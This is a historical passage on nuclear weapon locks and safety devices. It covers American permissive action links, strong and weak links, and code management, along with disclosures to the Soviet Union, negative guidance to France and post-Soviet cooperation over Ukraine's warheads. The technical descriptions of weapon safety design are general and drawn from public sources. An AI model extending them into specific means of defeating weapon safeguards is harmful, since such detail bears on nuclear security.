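Sandia's engineers had no specification to design against, because nobody had defined the threats or the proper response to them. An engineer protecting a weapon against fire can measure how hot burning fuel gets, but no such measurement exists for a determined thief. Sandia therefore set up separate teams to play the adversary and hired outside firms to do the same. The development work was complete by about 1965, but no weapon programme had asked for the result, and Sandia shelved it.

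Later weapons got protection of this kind. The U.S. Department of Defense describes an active protection system that senses attempts to reach a weapon's critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. Not every American weapon has one. In Categories D and F, the PAL is deep inside the weapon, under a tamper-resistant skin.

Such a lock is now part of the warhead's design and can no longer be taken out and fitted to a different weapon. Its designers have to know which components the weapon cannot work without, where they are, and how much damage makes them useless. They have to fit the protective skin into a warhead with little spare room. They also have to show that the protective system will not go off when a truck hits a pothole, and that it will not cause an accident if it does go off. All this requires knowing the warhead's internal design, which is one reason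 governments find the best locks so hard to share.

### Disabling a weapon and changing its code

Troops who are about to lose a weapon to the enemy cannot rely on the lock alone, since the enemy may have plenty of time to defeat it. In the early 1960s, American units in Europe planned to blow up their weapons with external explosive charges, or to burn them as a last resort. The Pentagon required them to be able to destroy all the weapons at a site promptly. On a tour of Europe, Stevens watched units rehearse this and admired their efficiency, but he thought only afterwards about what the explosions would do to everything nearby.

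Command disablement is a nonviolent way to achieve the same end. A person deliberately activates a system that puts essential parts of the warhead out of action. The U.S. Department of Defense says this makes the warhead inoperable. Stevens defines it more cautiously, as making one or more parts inoperable for a period of time against a specific threat. Stevens's definition is probably the better guide, because a state that captures a disabled weapon still has its nuclear material and may be able to repair the rest. Unlike active protection, command disablement also requires someone to be there to activate it.

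Units must also change the codes in their weapons when people who know them leave their posts, or when an exercise or mistake reveals a code. They must then make sure that headquarters has the new codes. By the 1990s, American forces were doing this with equipment accumulated over 30 to 40 years, which varied by weapon and was increasingly hard to maintain.

Sandia began work on a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995. According to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*, it first became operational with American weapons in Europe on 30 November, apparently in 2001. The project team planned to replace the remaining equipment by the end of 2003 or early 2004. The system had fourteen products, nine of them software, and its field equipment fitted into a case the size of a small suitcase. Staff could use the system to lock, unlock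 and recode weapons, and to check and track the codes.

The main improvement was end-to-end encryption. Together with a modification of the B61 bomb, the system allowed a unit to recode weapons without exposing the codes, so the people doing the recoding do not need to know them. This protects against an insider who could otherwise learn a code of any length. It also makes the lock depend on software. The Code Management System had about 160,000 lines of source code, not counting comments, and an error there could presumably leave a headquarters with the wrong code for a working weapon.

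### Strong links and weak links

The devices against accidents work on different principles from the locks, because fire and lightning involve no adversary who can choose a target or learn from failure. American designers put the components that are critical to detonation inside an exclusion region, behind a barrier that blocks outside energy. The barrier needs a gate so that the weapon can work, and switches called strong links serve as the gates. When a strong link is open, it acts as a shut gate, and energy from outside cannot get in.

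The U.S. Department of Defense groups the design rules under four headings. The barrier itself provides isolation. Incompatibility means the strong link responds only to a signal that nothing in its surroundings is likely to produce. Inoperability means that, before the barrier fails, the weapon loses the ability to detonate. Independence means a flaw in one strong link should not affect the other.

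The unique signal is meant to provide incompatibility. Elliott writes that a strong link usually checks a sequence of 24 events and locks up if the sequence is wrong. If each event is a long or a short pulse, there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns, so a random sequence would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching. But electrical noise is not really random. A sparking wire may produce a long run of similar pulses, so engineers also avoid regular or repetitive patterns.

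The main difference between a unique signal and a PAL code is that the signal's pattern does not have to be secret, because its purpose is to exclude accidents. The strong links also add obstacles to using a weapon without the proper codes and signals. Elliott says they make this "effectively impossible", but the U.S. Department of Defense promises only delay, even from a PAL.

A strong link cannot survive every fire, and a melted switch might let current through. Designers therefore pair each strong link with a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. A typical weak link is a capacitor in the firing set. In the handbook's example, the capacitor fails at 450 °F (about 230 °C) and the strong link at 1,100 °F (about 590 °C). As the weapon heats up, it becomes unable to detonate while the strong link is still working. The two parts should sit close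 together, since a fire that heated only one end of the warhead might otherwise destroy the strong link first.

The weak link gives protection only if it fails in an accident. It must also survive years of storage, transport and vibration, because the weapon will not work if the link has already failed.

### One in a million

The American limits on the probability of premature detonation are one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, which include wartime flight, and one in a million per accident. Carl Walske, chairman of the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set out standards for premature detonation in a letter of 14 March 1968.

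A one-in-a-billion chance per weapon means a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that any weapon in a stockpile of 10,000 would ever detonate in normal conditions. No test could confirm such a rate directly, because nobody can observe a billion weapon lifetimes. Engineers have to argue for it from the design, which is harder when the design is complicated. In the mid-1960s Sandia tried a computer program meant to calculate the probability of failure in complex electrical systems. The trial case was an imaginary kitchen stove, and Stevens recalls that even this was too complex for the program. The argument is much easier when a design relies on a few simple barriers that engineers can test separately.

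Suppose each strong link wrongly lets energy through in 1 accident out of 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same accident is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This just meets the requirement, which either strong link alone would miss by a factor of 1,000.

Suppose a single cause, such as a shared manufacturing flaw, defeats both links in 1 accident out of 100,000, or 10 in a million. Adding the one in a million from independent failures gives a total of about 11 in a million, eleven times the permitted figure. If each link were ten times less likely to fail on its own, the independent part would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 10 in a million because the shared cause would remain.

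A weapon typically has two strong links with different signal patterns, and often different mechanisms, so that a single cause is less likely to defeat both. Shared causes can easily arise. In 1962 a loose nut moved the switches on four bombs at once. The same reasoning supports Sandia's separation of locks from safety devices. If a PAL and a strong link shared a component, one fault could remove both barriers. In 1967 a committee under the physicist Edward Teller was considering a mechanical safety feature for the nuclear part of all bombs. Jack Howard of Sandia wrote to Teller urging careful thought, because Livermore's proposed version would have mixed safety with use control.

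Strong and weak links protect the electrical path, but a crash or a fire can also set off a weapon's conventional explosive directly. Under a separate requirement, if the explosive starts to detonate at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. When a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the conventional explosive in two of its bombs went off when they hit the ground. There was no nuclear detonation, but the explosions scattered plutonium, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Explosives that resist shock and fire reduce this danger, but they are heavier and bulkier, so designers left them out of some warheads.

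### What a correct code proves

A PAL opens for anyone who enters the right code. The code shows only that someone with access to it released it, not that the warning of an attack was genuine, the target was well chosen or the President was in a fit state to decide. If the President gives a disastrous order through the proper channels, the locks will open as designed, and so will the strong links once the crew has done its part.

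The lock's effect therefore depends on who holds the codes. Elliott points out that the further down the chain of command the codes go, the more likely someone is to reveal or misuse them. If the American custodian at an air base keeps the code in a safe, the lock stops the allied pilot but not the custodian. If the regional commander holds the code, the lock restrains everyone at the base. If only the national leadership can release the code, the lock restrains every commander in the field, but the code may fail to arrive, as Lemnitzer feared.

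## Telling the Soviet Union about the lock, 1961–1963

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the general counsel of the U.S. Department of Defense, described the permissive action link in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, and American officials made sure that Soviet diplomats noticed it. Kennedy had ordered the locks for NATO only six months earlier, and few if any were in place. The United States told the Soviets about them mainly because of the Cuban missile crisis that October, when officials in Washington were unsure who could fire the Soviet weapons on the island.

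### Who could fire the missiles in Cuba

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. He wanted to stop Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, from disclaiming responsibility for the missiles. But the policy also made both countries depend on the discipline of Soviet officers thousands of miles from Moscow, because the United States had promised to retaliate even if one of them fired without orders.

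Khrushchev tried to reassure Kennedy in a letter of 27 October, writing that Soviet officers held the weapons and that this ruled out accidental use. On the same day, a Soviet anti-aircraft crew shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Soviet officers on the island had decided to do this without asking Moscow, though Washington did not know that at the time. The missile was not nuclear, but the incident gave reason to doubt Khrushchev's assurance.

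The Soviet orders on nuclear weapons were stricter than American officials could know. General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had no authority at any time in the crisis to fire either the medium-range missiles or the short-range battlefield missiles. His troops also stored the warheads apart from the missiles, and he could not release the warheads on his own authority.

Pliev might well have had more freedom. In the late summer of 1962 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovskii, considered letting him use the short-range missiles against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defence left. A written order was ready on 8 September, but Malinovskii declined to sign it. An instruction and the separate storage of the warheads therefore restrained Pliev. As far as historians know, he would not have needed a code to disobey.

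On 17 November, after the crisis had been settled, CIA director John McCone told Kennedy and former President Dwight Eisenhower that the United States still had a "missiles in Cuba" problem (Coleman, *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*). Khrushchev had agreed to take the medium-range missiles home, but McCone was concerned about at least four kinds of short-range missile. McNaughton gave his speech about a month later.

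The United States had revealed some information about the locks before the Cuban missile crisis. In the spring of 1961, more than a year earlier, Sandia engineers showed a prototype at congressional hearings, and that same year the Pentagon helped with press coverage of the subject. This coverage was probably meant for Americans who feared that a deranged officer might start a war. After the crisis, American officials began to aim the information at Moscow.

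### A public speech and some private conversations

Officials could not give Restricted Data to Moscow without making it public, which is probably why they conveyed their message through a lecture McNaughton gave in Michigan. American officials could then point Soviet diplomats to the lecture without disclosing anything that was not already public.

McNaughton gave a talk titled "Arms Restraint in Military Decisions" at an international symposium on arms control. Arms control usually meant treaties, which required negotiation and often inspection. A government could put locks on its own weapons without negotiation or inspection, whether or not its rival did the same, and hope that the rival would follow. The proceedings appeared in an academic journal in 1963, so Soviet specialists could study the text.

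The press coverage of 1961 belongs on the lowest of the four levels of sharing, since it mainly revealed that such a device existed. The speech went somewhat further. A Soviet engineer could learn from it what the lock was for and roughly how it controlled a weapon, but not how the switch recognised the code, where it sat in the circuit, or how its designers kept a thief from wiring around it.

That outline was still useful because the first electromechanical locks, Category A, were simple devices, and a competent weapons laboratory that understood their purpose could probably have designed its own. The Soviet Union could also have copied the American policy of keeping the code away from the people who held the weapon, which needed no special engineering.

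The next contacts were private. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, scientists from rival countries meet as individuals to discuss nuclear dangers. Before the September 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, the American government briefed some of the American academics about the locks so that they could raise the subject with their Soviet colleagues. A meeting in Chicago the same year offered another chance to discuss it.

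Academics had some advantages over diplomats. A Soviet scientist could show interest in the lock without admitting on his government's behalf that Soviet weapons lacked one. He could also ask questions, which a reader of McNaughton's speech could not. But the academics were not free to pass on Restricted Data, and probably few of them knew much about the inside of a warhead. Their conversations most likely covered the general idea of the lock rather than its design.

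The Soviet side also reportedly received an American film about the two-person rule. This disclosure is hard to place on the same scale because the rule is a procedure with no hidden parts. A film of two people checking each other's actions shows almost everything needed to copy the rule, though an army would still have to train its crews and make them follow it when nobody was inspecting.

None of these contacts is known to have included drawings or components. The evidence is uneven. McNaughton's words are in print, but the value of the conversations in Dubrovnik and Chicago depends on what the participants said and whether the Soviet scientists passed it on to people who built or commanded nuclear weapons.

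### Two objections in Washington

Some US officials feared that locks would make the Soviet force more dangerous. Soviet leaders could prevent an unauthorised launch by keeping warheads away from missiles, as they had in Cuba, but this made the missiles slower to launch. With reliable locks, they could leave the warheads mounted and still expect their officers to wait for a code. More Soviet missiles might then stand at full alert, giving the United States less warning of an attack. American experience partly supported this fear, since the Pentagon had come to favour locks in Europe partly because they let commanders disperse weapons earlier.

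Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much the locks reduce the danger and how much the Soviet Union changes its behaviour in response. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock cuts the daily chance of an unauthorised launch from an alert missile to a tenth of what it was, and that Soviet leaders then keep their missiles on alert for five times as many days. The overall chance of an unauthorised launch falls by about half. But a lock does not stop the leaders themselves from ordering an attack because of a false warning. If that risk also grows in proportion to the time on alert, it becomes five times as great.

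The best answer to the objection is that the Soviet Union might raise its readiness anyway. Its leaders had to worry about an American first strike, and missiles without warheads are of little use to a country under attack. The leaders would be most tempted to mount the warheads in a severe crisis, when communications might fail and officers would be under the greatest strain. If the missiles were going to be ready at such a moment, the United States was safer with locks on them. Sharing the locks was therefore a bet that they would restrain Soviet officers more than they emboldened Soviet leaders. Nobody in Washington could prove this in 1962, and the objection was serious.

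The other objection was political, because only weeks after the crisis the public might conclude that the administration was giving nuclear secrets to the enemy. An open speech by a senior official largely avoided this problem, since governments usually hand over secrets in private. Knowing that a weapon has a coded lock also does not reveal the code, so McNaughton's explanation would have given very little help to a Soviet unit that captured an American bomb, and might even have made Soviet units less eager to capture one.

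The private briefings would be harder to defend if they became known, because the government was using private citizens to reach Soviet scientists. But as long as the academics kept to what McNaughton had already said, officials could answer that the briefings had only drawn attention to public information.

### Whether the Soviet Union followed the advice

Soviet missiles did later have electronic locks. The evidence includes an article by Vladimir Tolubko, the general who commanded the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces from 1972 to 1985, and research by Stephen Meyer, an American specialist on Soviet nuclear forces. Tolubko had an interest in presenting his forces as firmly under control, so Meyer's research is important as confirmation, provided that he did not rely on Tolubko's article.

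When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile. It could not operate the weapons, because they depended on electronic locks and a command system that Russia controlled. This is further evidence that the Soviet leadership had found a way, at least by then, to stop people who physically held the weapons from using them.

The Soviet Union had locks some time after the Americans explained theirs, but the explanation may not have been the reason, because the Soviet Union had strong reasons of its own to want them. The Communist Party had long distrusted independent military power, and it placed political officers and the security services inside the armed forces. A device that kept the final decision in Moscow suited this system very well. Soviet leaders had also just lived through the Cuban crisis, and knew better than the Americans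 how much had depended on Pliev's obedience.

The need for locks also grew as the missiles changed. When crews had to bring warheads out of storage and spend hours preparing a missile, keeping the warheads and missiles apart gave the leadership much of the control it wanted. The leadership lost that safeguard once missiles stood in silos with their warheads mounted. A Soviet engineer facing this change could have thought of a coded switch without hearing about the American one. Moscow also had to keep control of the warheads intended for its Warsaw Pact allies, much as Washington did in NATO.

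The type of lock further weakens the causal claim. The lock McNaughton could describe was for weapons that NATO forces held in Europe. The Soviet evidence concerns missiles, whose locks may have been closer to a coded switch system. In August 1963 the US Department of Defense was still putting off a decision on a lock for its Minuteman missiles, so Soviet designers had no Minuteman lock to copy. They could still have applied the general idea of the NATO lock to missiles.

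Even if Soviet designers did learn something from the United States, the private contacts may not have been the source. The hearings and press reports of 1961 were open to them, and President Johnson spoke publicly about codes and electronic devices in 1964. The locks themselves would look much the same whether the designers had acted on the American hint or ignored it, so a historian would need more direct evidence that the contacts mattered, such as a Soviet report of the Dubrovnik conversations that reached the missile designers, or a Soviet programme that changed course soon after those conversations.

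More modest effects are plausible. Soviet officials who already wanted locks could have pointed to the American programme in arguments with their own generals, who presumably disliked locks as much as American generals did. Soviet leaders may also have thought accidental war a little less likely once they knew that the United States was restraining its own officers. Neither effect would have required the Soviet Union to use any American engineering.

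### The supposed offer of 1971

Some accounts say that the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. This cannot have been the first approach, since McNaughton had spoken more than eight years earlier. The date may come from confusion with the agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that the two governments signed on 30 September 1971, in which each promised to "maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary" its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use.

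That agreement did not oblige either side to give the other a lock, or even to explain one. Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, groups the American–Soviet agreements of 1971–73 with the hot line, the direct link between Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. American negotiators may have talked about locks again while they worked on the 1971 text, but a promise by each country to look after its own weapons is weak evidence of an offer to share technology. The United States also began to help France with its locks in the early 1970s, and a careless writer could easily confuse the two episodes.

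## Guiding France without giving designs in the 1970s

In June 1972 American and French officials began secret talks on the safety of nuclear weapons. The Americans were allowed to explain the principles of the permissive action link (PAL) but not its details. France was an ally, but not a close nuclear partner like Britain, with which the United States routinely exchanged warhead designs. President Charles de Gaulle had taken France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966. France built its own warheads and decided alone when to use them, and for most of the 1960s the United States had refused to help with its nuclear weapons. The case shows how much the United States would tell a friendly government about locks when it could not control that government's weapons.

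### From refusal to "minimal aid"

William Burr of the National Security Archive collected the American documents on this cooperation in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. President Eisenhower had been willing to share nuclear weapons technology with France, but the Atomic Energy Act prevented it and some of his officials opposed it. Some feared that a small French force could set off a nuclear war. According to Burr's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (2011), President Kennedy told the British prime minister that American help for France would make the West Germans more likely to want nuclear weapons too. President Johnson made refusing such help formal policy in 1964.

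Richard Nixon thought a more effective French force would strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles, and in February 1970 Nixon and President Georges Pompidou agreed in general terms that the two countries could cooperate. The White House then spent about a year reviewing what to offer.

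Nuclear safety came into this review because the French, who had broken off discussions of it in the 1960s, raised it again in 1970. American officials were receptive, partly because they expected to learn more about the French arsenal from the talks. In March 1971 Nixon approved what his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, called "minimal aid" for French missiles, along with moderate steps on safety and computer exports. The White House issued one directive for missiles and computers and another for safety. Officials argued bitterly over the missile aid but much less over the safety talks. Kissinger told Nixon that limited aid would be a political gesture to Paris without a major change in American policy towards other countries.

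### What the French could learn about locks

Before the talks could start, the government needed the support of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that had pressed for locks on the weapons in Europe a decade earlier. Pentagon and State Department officials lobbied its chairman, Senator John Pastore. Theodore Eliot of the State Department described a committee hearing to Kissinger in *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Hearings on Projected Nuclear Safety Talks* (1971). Members asked who had proposed the talks, what the Americans could share, and how the talks might affect relations with Moscow. Eliot reported that most members favoured the talks, though Senator Stuart Symington did not.

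Secretary of State William Rogers cabled the instructions to the Paris embassy on 15 November 1971. Rogers's *Military Relations with France* (1971) contains a letter from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to Jean Blancard, his counterpart in the French armaments ministry. Foster listed the safety procedures and systems the two sides could discuss. He ruled out exchanging Restricted Data, the legal class of secrets that includes weapon design, or Formerly Restricted Data, which the government has moved out of that class but still keeps secret.

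The ban on Formerly Restricted Data was awkward, because that category includes information on how to store nuclear weapons and keep them safe. The officials drew the line between principles and details, though it may not have been firm. The Wilson Center points to a December 1971 document suggesting that some Formerly Restricted Data would be disclosed. In May 1972 a State Department official told the British embassy that the talks would include no Restricted Data that the French did not already have, according to Handyside's *Status Report on Proposed Nuclear Safety Talks with the French* (1972). Taken literally, this was looser than Foster's letter, because it allowed discussion of secrets that French scientists had discovered for themselves.

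On paper, then, American officials could tell the French roughly as much about the PAL as McNaughton had told a public audience in Michigan nine years earlier. But in a private meeting, the French could also ask questions and describe their own arrangements. State Department officials came away thinking that the French were cautious about safety. By April 1974 the talks had dealt mostly with safety, but the French mainly wanted more help with operations, as Cotter noted in *Nuclear Safety Talks with France* (1974).

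### How negative guidance works

Negative guidance means telling foreign scientists whether an approach is promising without giving them a design. The French described something they were building or considering, and the Americans compared it with what they knew from their own programme and said whether it was likely to work. If they said no, the French dropped the idea and came back with another. Neither side handed over drawings, and the Americans never had to describe one of their own weapons. American scientists later used the same method with Russian scientists.

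Robert Galley, the French defence minister, asked for this kind of help on two secret visits to the United States in the summer of 1973. Kissinger explained the idea to him in August: "we can critique what you are doing. We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'" Kissinger believed this did not need the consent of Congress, and Galley agreed that "choosing between two ways of triggering doesn't need Congressional approval".

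Galley was talking about the trigger of a French warhead, probably the small fission bomb that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. The declassified papers connect negative guidance with warhead design, and they do not support the claim in some later accounts that the Americans invented it to help France with its locks. The safety talks had their own rules, which let the Americans explain the principle of a PAL openly. American and French engineers may still have used something like negative guidance when they talked about locks, but there is no record of it.

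It is also unclear when the French began to receive negative guidance. The Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman reported that they received it in "The Covert French Connection" (1989), drawing on interviews with more than 100 former officials. The documents confirm that Galley asked and that Kissinger was interested, but Kissinger told colleagues he wanted to make Galley "drool" and then give him nothing for a while, because he hoped to use the aid to influence French policy in Europe. At the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described the new topics as "essentially dormant". The next year President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing complained to President Ford about the slow pace and said it would help if the Americans could tell his people more "negatively".

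The Wilson Center suggests that approval may not have come until Jimmy Carter was president. Ullman's sources thought the cooperation was probably most intense during his presidency. They admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had general permission to talk.

### How much ten answers can give away

Suppose a baker wants to copy a rival's cake. She has worked out that ten choices matter and that each has two plausible options, such as butter or oil, or a hot or cool oven. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible recipes. The rival will not give her his recipe, but he agrees to tell her when she is going wrong. She says she plans to use butter, and he says this is a mistake, so she knows he uses oil. She then says she will use a cool oven, and he tells her to carry on.

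Each answer halves the number of possible recipes, so after ten answers only one of the 1,024 is left, although the rival has never described his cake. Working alone, the baker would have needed to bake about 500 cakes on average if a failed cake didn't reveal which choice was wrong. Twenty answers could distinguish more than a million recipes. When there are only two options, a "no" is as informative as a "yes", so Galley was requesting more than he made it sound when he asked about two ways of triggering.

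Ten answers give this much information only if each one halves the remaining possibilities. If the baker guesses one spice out of twenty and hears that it is wrong, she still has nineteen to try. She also has to know which choices matter, and the rival will not mention an ingredient she has never thought of. Even with the right recipe, she may not know how long to beat the eggs or how the batter should feel. Negative guidance therefore protects a secret less well as the other side advances, and worst once it has narrowed the problem to a few good options. Foster thought France had the "worst nuclear program in the world", but Ullman's sources considered it highly sophisticated. If they were right, a few answers could have helped France a great deal.

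Real experts are also unlikely to answer only "yes" or "no". Kissinger offered to "critique" French work, and a critic who explains why an approach fails reveals much more than a one-word answer would. Even a pause or a change of subject can be a hint. But the French had to describe their own designs to get an answer, so the Americans also learned about French weapons.

### The law behind the method

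France had tested a bomb in 1960, so it counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, even though it had not joined the treaty. The accounts that say the United States used negative guidance to get round the treaty are therefore almost certainly wrong. Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, makes the same point in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, where he calls France a legitimate possessor of nuclear weapons in the treaty's sense.

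The treaty did matter to American officials in other ways. The State Department and the arms control agency feared that secret help for France would make the United States look insincere about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1975 Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told the French that the treaty, along with the partial ban on nuclear tests, complicated their wish to use the American test site in Nevada. But when French officials pressed him for negative guidance, he said the obstacle was the Atomic Energy Act. In 1973 Kissinger and Galley had talked about avoiding Congress because the Act gives it a say in exchanges of weapon design data.

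The method may not have avoided the Act. An American who used secret test results to tell a French designer that his trigger would fail had arguably disclosed some of those results. Sonnenfeldt's caution suggests that the White House saw this risk. Ullman wrote that the cooperation had "almost certainly" broken American law, in particular the 1958 amendment that in practice limited such help to Britain. He conceded that most of the exchanges had avoided weapon design and much of the technology was unclassified.

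The administration of George H. W. Bush rejected the charge in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. It said the cooperation was entirely consistent with the Act and rested on a 1961 agreement with France, which stopped operating in 1966 and resumed in 1972. But that agreement covered training, military planning, protection against the effects of nuclear weapons, and the operation of delivery systems. Advice on a warhead's trigger does not seem to fit any of these. The two governments did not amend the agreement until 1985, when they allowed exchanges of certain classified information on the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities and installations. Tertrais thinks the amendment brought the cooperation into line with American law, and that Washington may earlier have violated the spirit of the Act and at times perhaps its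 letter.

The gap in the 1961 agreement may also explain why the rules for the safety talks were so strict. The agreement's list of subjects did not clearly cover classified details of a lock, even though sharing them would have made French weapons harder to misuse and done little to make them more destructive.

### Keeping safety apart from missiles and warheads

A better lock makes a French warhead less likely to go off without an order, without improving its ability to reach a target. Help with missiles does change what a force can do to an enemy, and the White House at first tried to limit it. Nixon's directive, *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971, Wilson Center Digital Archive), allowed advice on existing missiles but nothing that would "provide France with a distinct new capability". French engineers sent summaries of their technical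 problems, the Americans replied with advice, and the two sides then met to discuss it. The French said this saved them time and money, and they soon asked for help with smaller warheads and the next generation of missiles.

The separation between safety and weapons development weakened in June 1975. Ford added underground testing to the safety programme, as the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* records. He wanted to make French underground tests safer and to persuade France to stop testing in the open air, which would reduce radioactive fallout. Both aims were reasonable, but Galley had also listed help with underground testing among the things France needed for its new weapons, because a state that tests underground can still develop warheads. On the day he expanded the safety programme, Ford also approved a wider programme of missile aid that included basic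 knowledge of how materials behave in nuclear weapons, though he still ruled out Restricted Data.

The effect of the safety talks on French weapons is unknown. No published document shows that France adopted an American type of lock or redesigned a French one after the talks, and French law severely restricts access to the records that might settle the question. Tertrais writes that, as far as is publicly known, the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything comparable that France could not have developed alone. When Ullman's article appeared, the French defence ministry confirmed that it had received American technical help but said that its forces did not depend on foreign technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). The ministry had an obvious interest in saying so, since independence was France's main stated reason for building the bomb.

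## Working with Russia on warhead security, 1991–2013

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, 3,429 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Ukraine had about half of them. American officials now had to worry about stolen or stranded warheads as well as a Soviet attack. Over the next two decades, American and Russian specialists worked together to protect the warheads, though as far as the public record shows, they never exchanged a coded lock.

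### Ukraine's locked weapons

Ukraine had missiles, bombers and roughly 1,650 warheads on its soil, while Moscow had the codes and the command system. Soviet designers had built these controls to restrain Soviet officers, but now they had to restrain a government with its own engineers and factories. Wiesner had thought the American locks of 1962 could not do this kind of job.

Experts thought Ukraine could overcome the barrier in 6 to 18 months. Senior Russian officers told Time that Ukraine was doing all it could to break the codes, especially those for its 500 cruise missiles and bombs, and would need six months to a year. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), Western analysts thought Ukraine could gain full operational control within 12 to 18 months. The Russian officers had an interest in alarming Washington, and the second estimate comes from research by George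 Bogden, a legal scholar who disputes the usual view that Ukraine could never have operated the weapons.

About 25 months passed between the Soviet collapse and the agreement in which Ukraine gave up the weapons. If the estimates were right and Ukraine had started at once, it would have had control by the middle of 1993. So the locks alone probably do not explain why it never took control. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, in the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, says that only a few marginal figures in Ukrainian politics wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent. The country also lacked the money and time to build the rest of a nuclear weapons programme. In an earlier article, Budjeryn (2022) adds that Ukraine was influenced by the international success of arms control and by strong rules against new nuclear states. The Ukrainian public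 was less sure about disarming. In a 1993 survey that Euromaidan Press cites, 45.3 per cent preferred nuclear status and 35 per cent preferred disarmament.

Ukraine also depended on Russia for maintenance. In November 1993, military observers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says* doubted that the Ukrainian military could keep the weapons at full strength. The newspaper reported that Russia had stopped regular maintenance in early 1992, while Time reported that Ukraine was turning the Russian engineers away. Either way, breaking the codes would not have enabled Ukraine to maintain the weapons.

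Moscow avoided relying on the locks where it could. In early 1992 Russian teams quickly removed the tactical weapons, which are smaller and can last for decades with little care. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, then a Ukrainian intelligence chief, told RFE/RL that Russia wanted to deprive Ukraine of the simplest nuclear devices.

Ukraine wanted to make sure that Russia could not launch missiles from Ukrainian soil without its consent. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), the options that April ranged from dumping sand on the silos to putting electronic barriers on the lines that carried Moscow's launch orders. An electronic barrier would have given Ukraine a veto over launches but no power to fire the missiles. But legal experts told the newspaper that blocking a launch was a form of control over nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to have.

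*The Disintegration of the USSR* (2025) also describes the Ukrainian negotiators' practical concerns. Ukraine wanted a share of the value of the warheads' uranium, which could be sold as reactor fuel. It also wanted to know who would pay to destroy the silos and bombers, and where and how the elimination would take place. On 14 January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a statement in Moscow that answered most of these questions. According to an account republished by Derechos Human Rights, Ukraine would send all the strategic warheads to Russia for elimination in return for security assurances, compensation for the uranium, and American help with the cost of dismantling the missiles and bombers. The Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 contained the assurances, which Russia later violated, as the National Security Archive notes. All the warheads had left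 Ukraine by 1996, according to the Belfer Center.

### An offer to talk about control

On 27 September 1991, a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow and before the Soviet Union broke up, President George H. W. Bush invited the Soviet government to talks on nuclear weapons. He wanted to discuss their safety and security, command arrangements, and how to improve protection against "unauthorized or accidental use".

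By 8 November, Pentagon staff had a third draft of a plan for the talks on command. The draft survives as the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Command and Control*. Because of the coup, the staff wanted to know who had political authority over the weapons, whether someone could bypass that authority, and whether the people who could technically fire the weapons were the people entitled to order it.

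The drafters doubted that they could teach the Soviets much about building a better system, because Soviet controls were "possibly tighter than US controls". American officials might suggest improvements if they spotted any, and they hoped to adopt useful Soviet ideas. They also hoped to learn more about Soviet command arrangements, so the offer was partly a way to gather intelligence.

The proposed topics started with a shared list of definitions and general descriptions of each side's chain of command, perhaps with visits to the two national command centres. Later the sides might discuss use control, but only policies, standards, design philosophy and ways of judging effectiveness. The staff thought some ideas that interested the Soviets, such as joint control over launches, were clearly against American interests. They also worried that open discussion would expose weak points in American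 command, and that third parties might learn about Soviet ones.

Seven weeks after the date on the draft, the central government that the Pentagon planned to talk to no longer existed. Most of the practical cooperation that followed dealt with transport, storage, accidents and counting, which were further from the decision to fire. The Pentagon worked with the Russian military, and the American weapons laboratories worked with their Russian counterparts.

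### Blankets, fences and a database

Bush signed the Nunn-Lugar legislation on 12 December 1991. The law, named after two senators, paid for help to move, store and dismantle Soviet weapons safely. The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. A member of the Pentagon team, writing for the Stimson Center, recalls that the two sides struggled to find a first project because the issues were so sensitive. The Russians first accepted armoured blankets, which they laid over warheads returning by train from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The blankets could protect any warhead without revealing anything about it. American aid also included railway cars and equipment for emergency crews.

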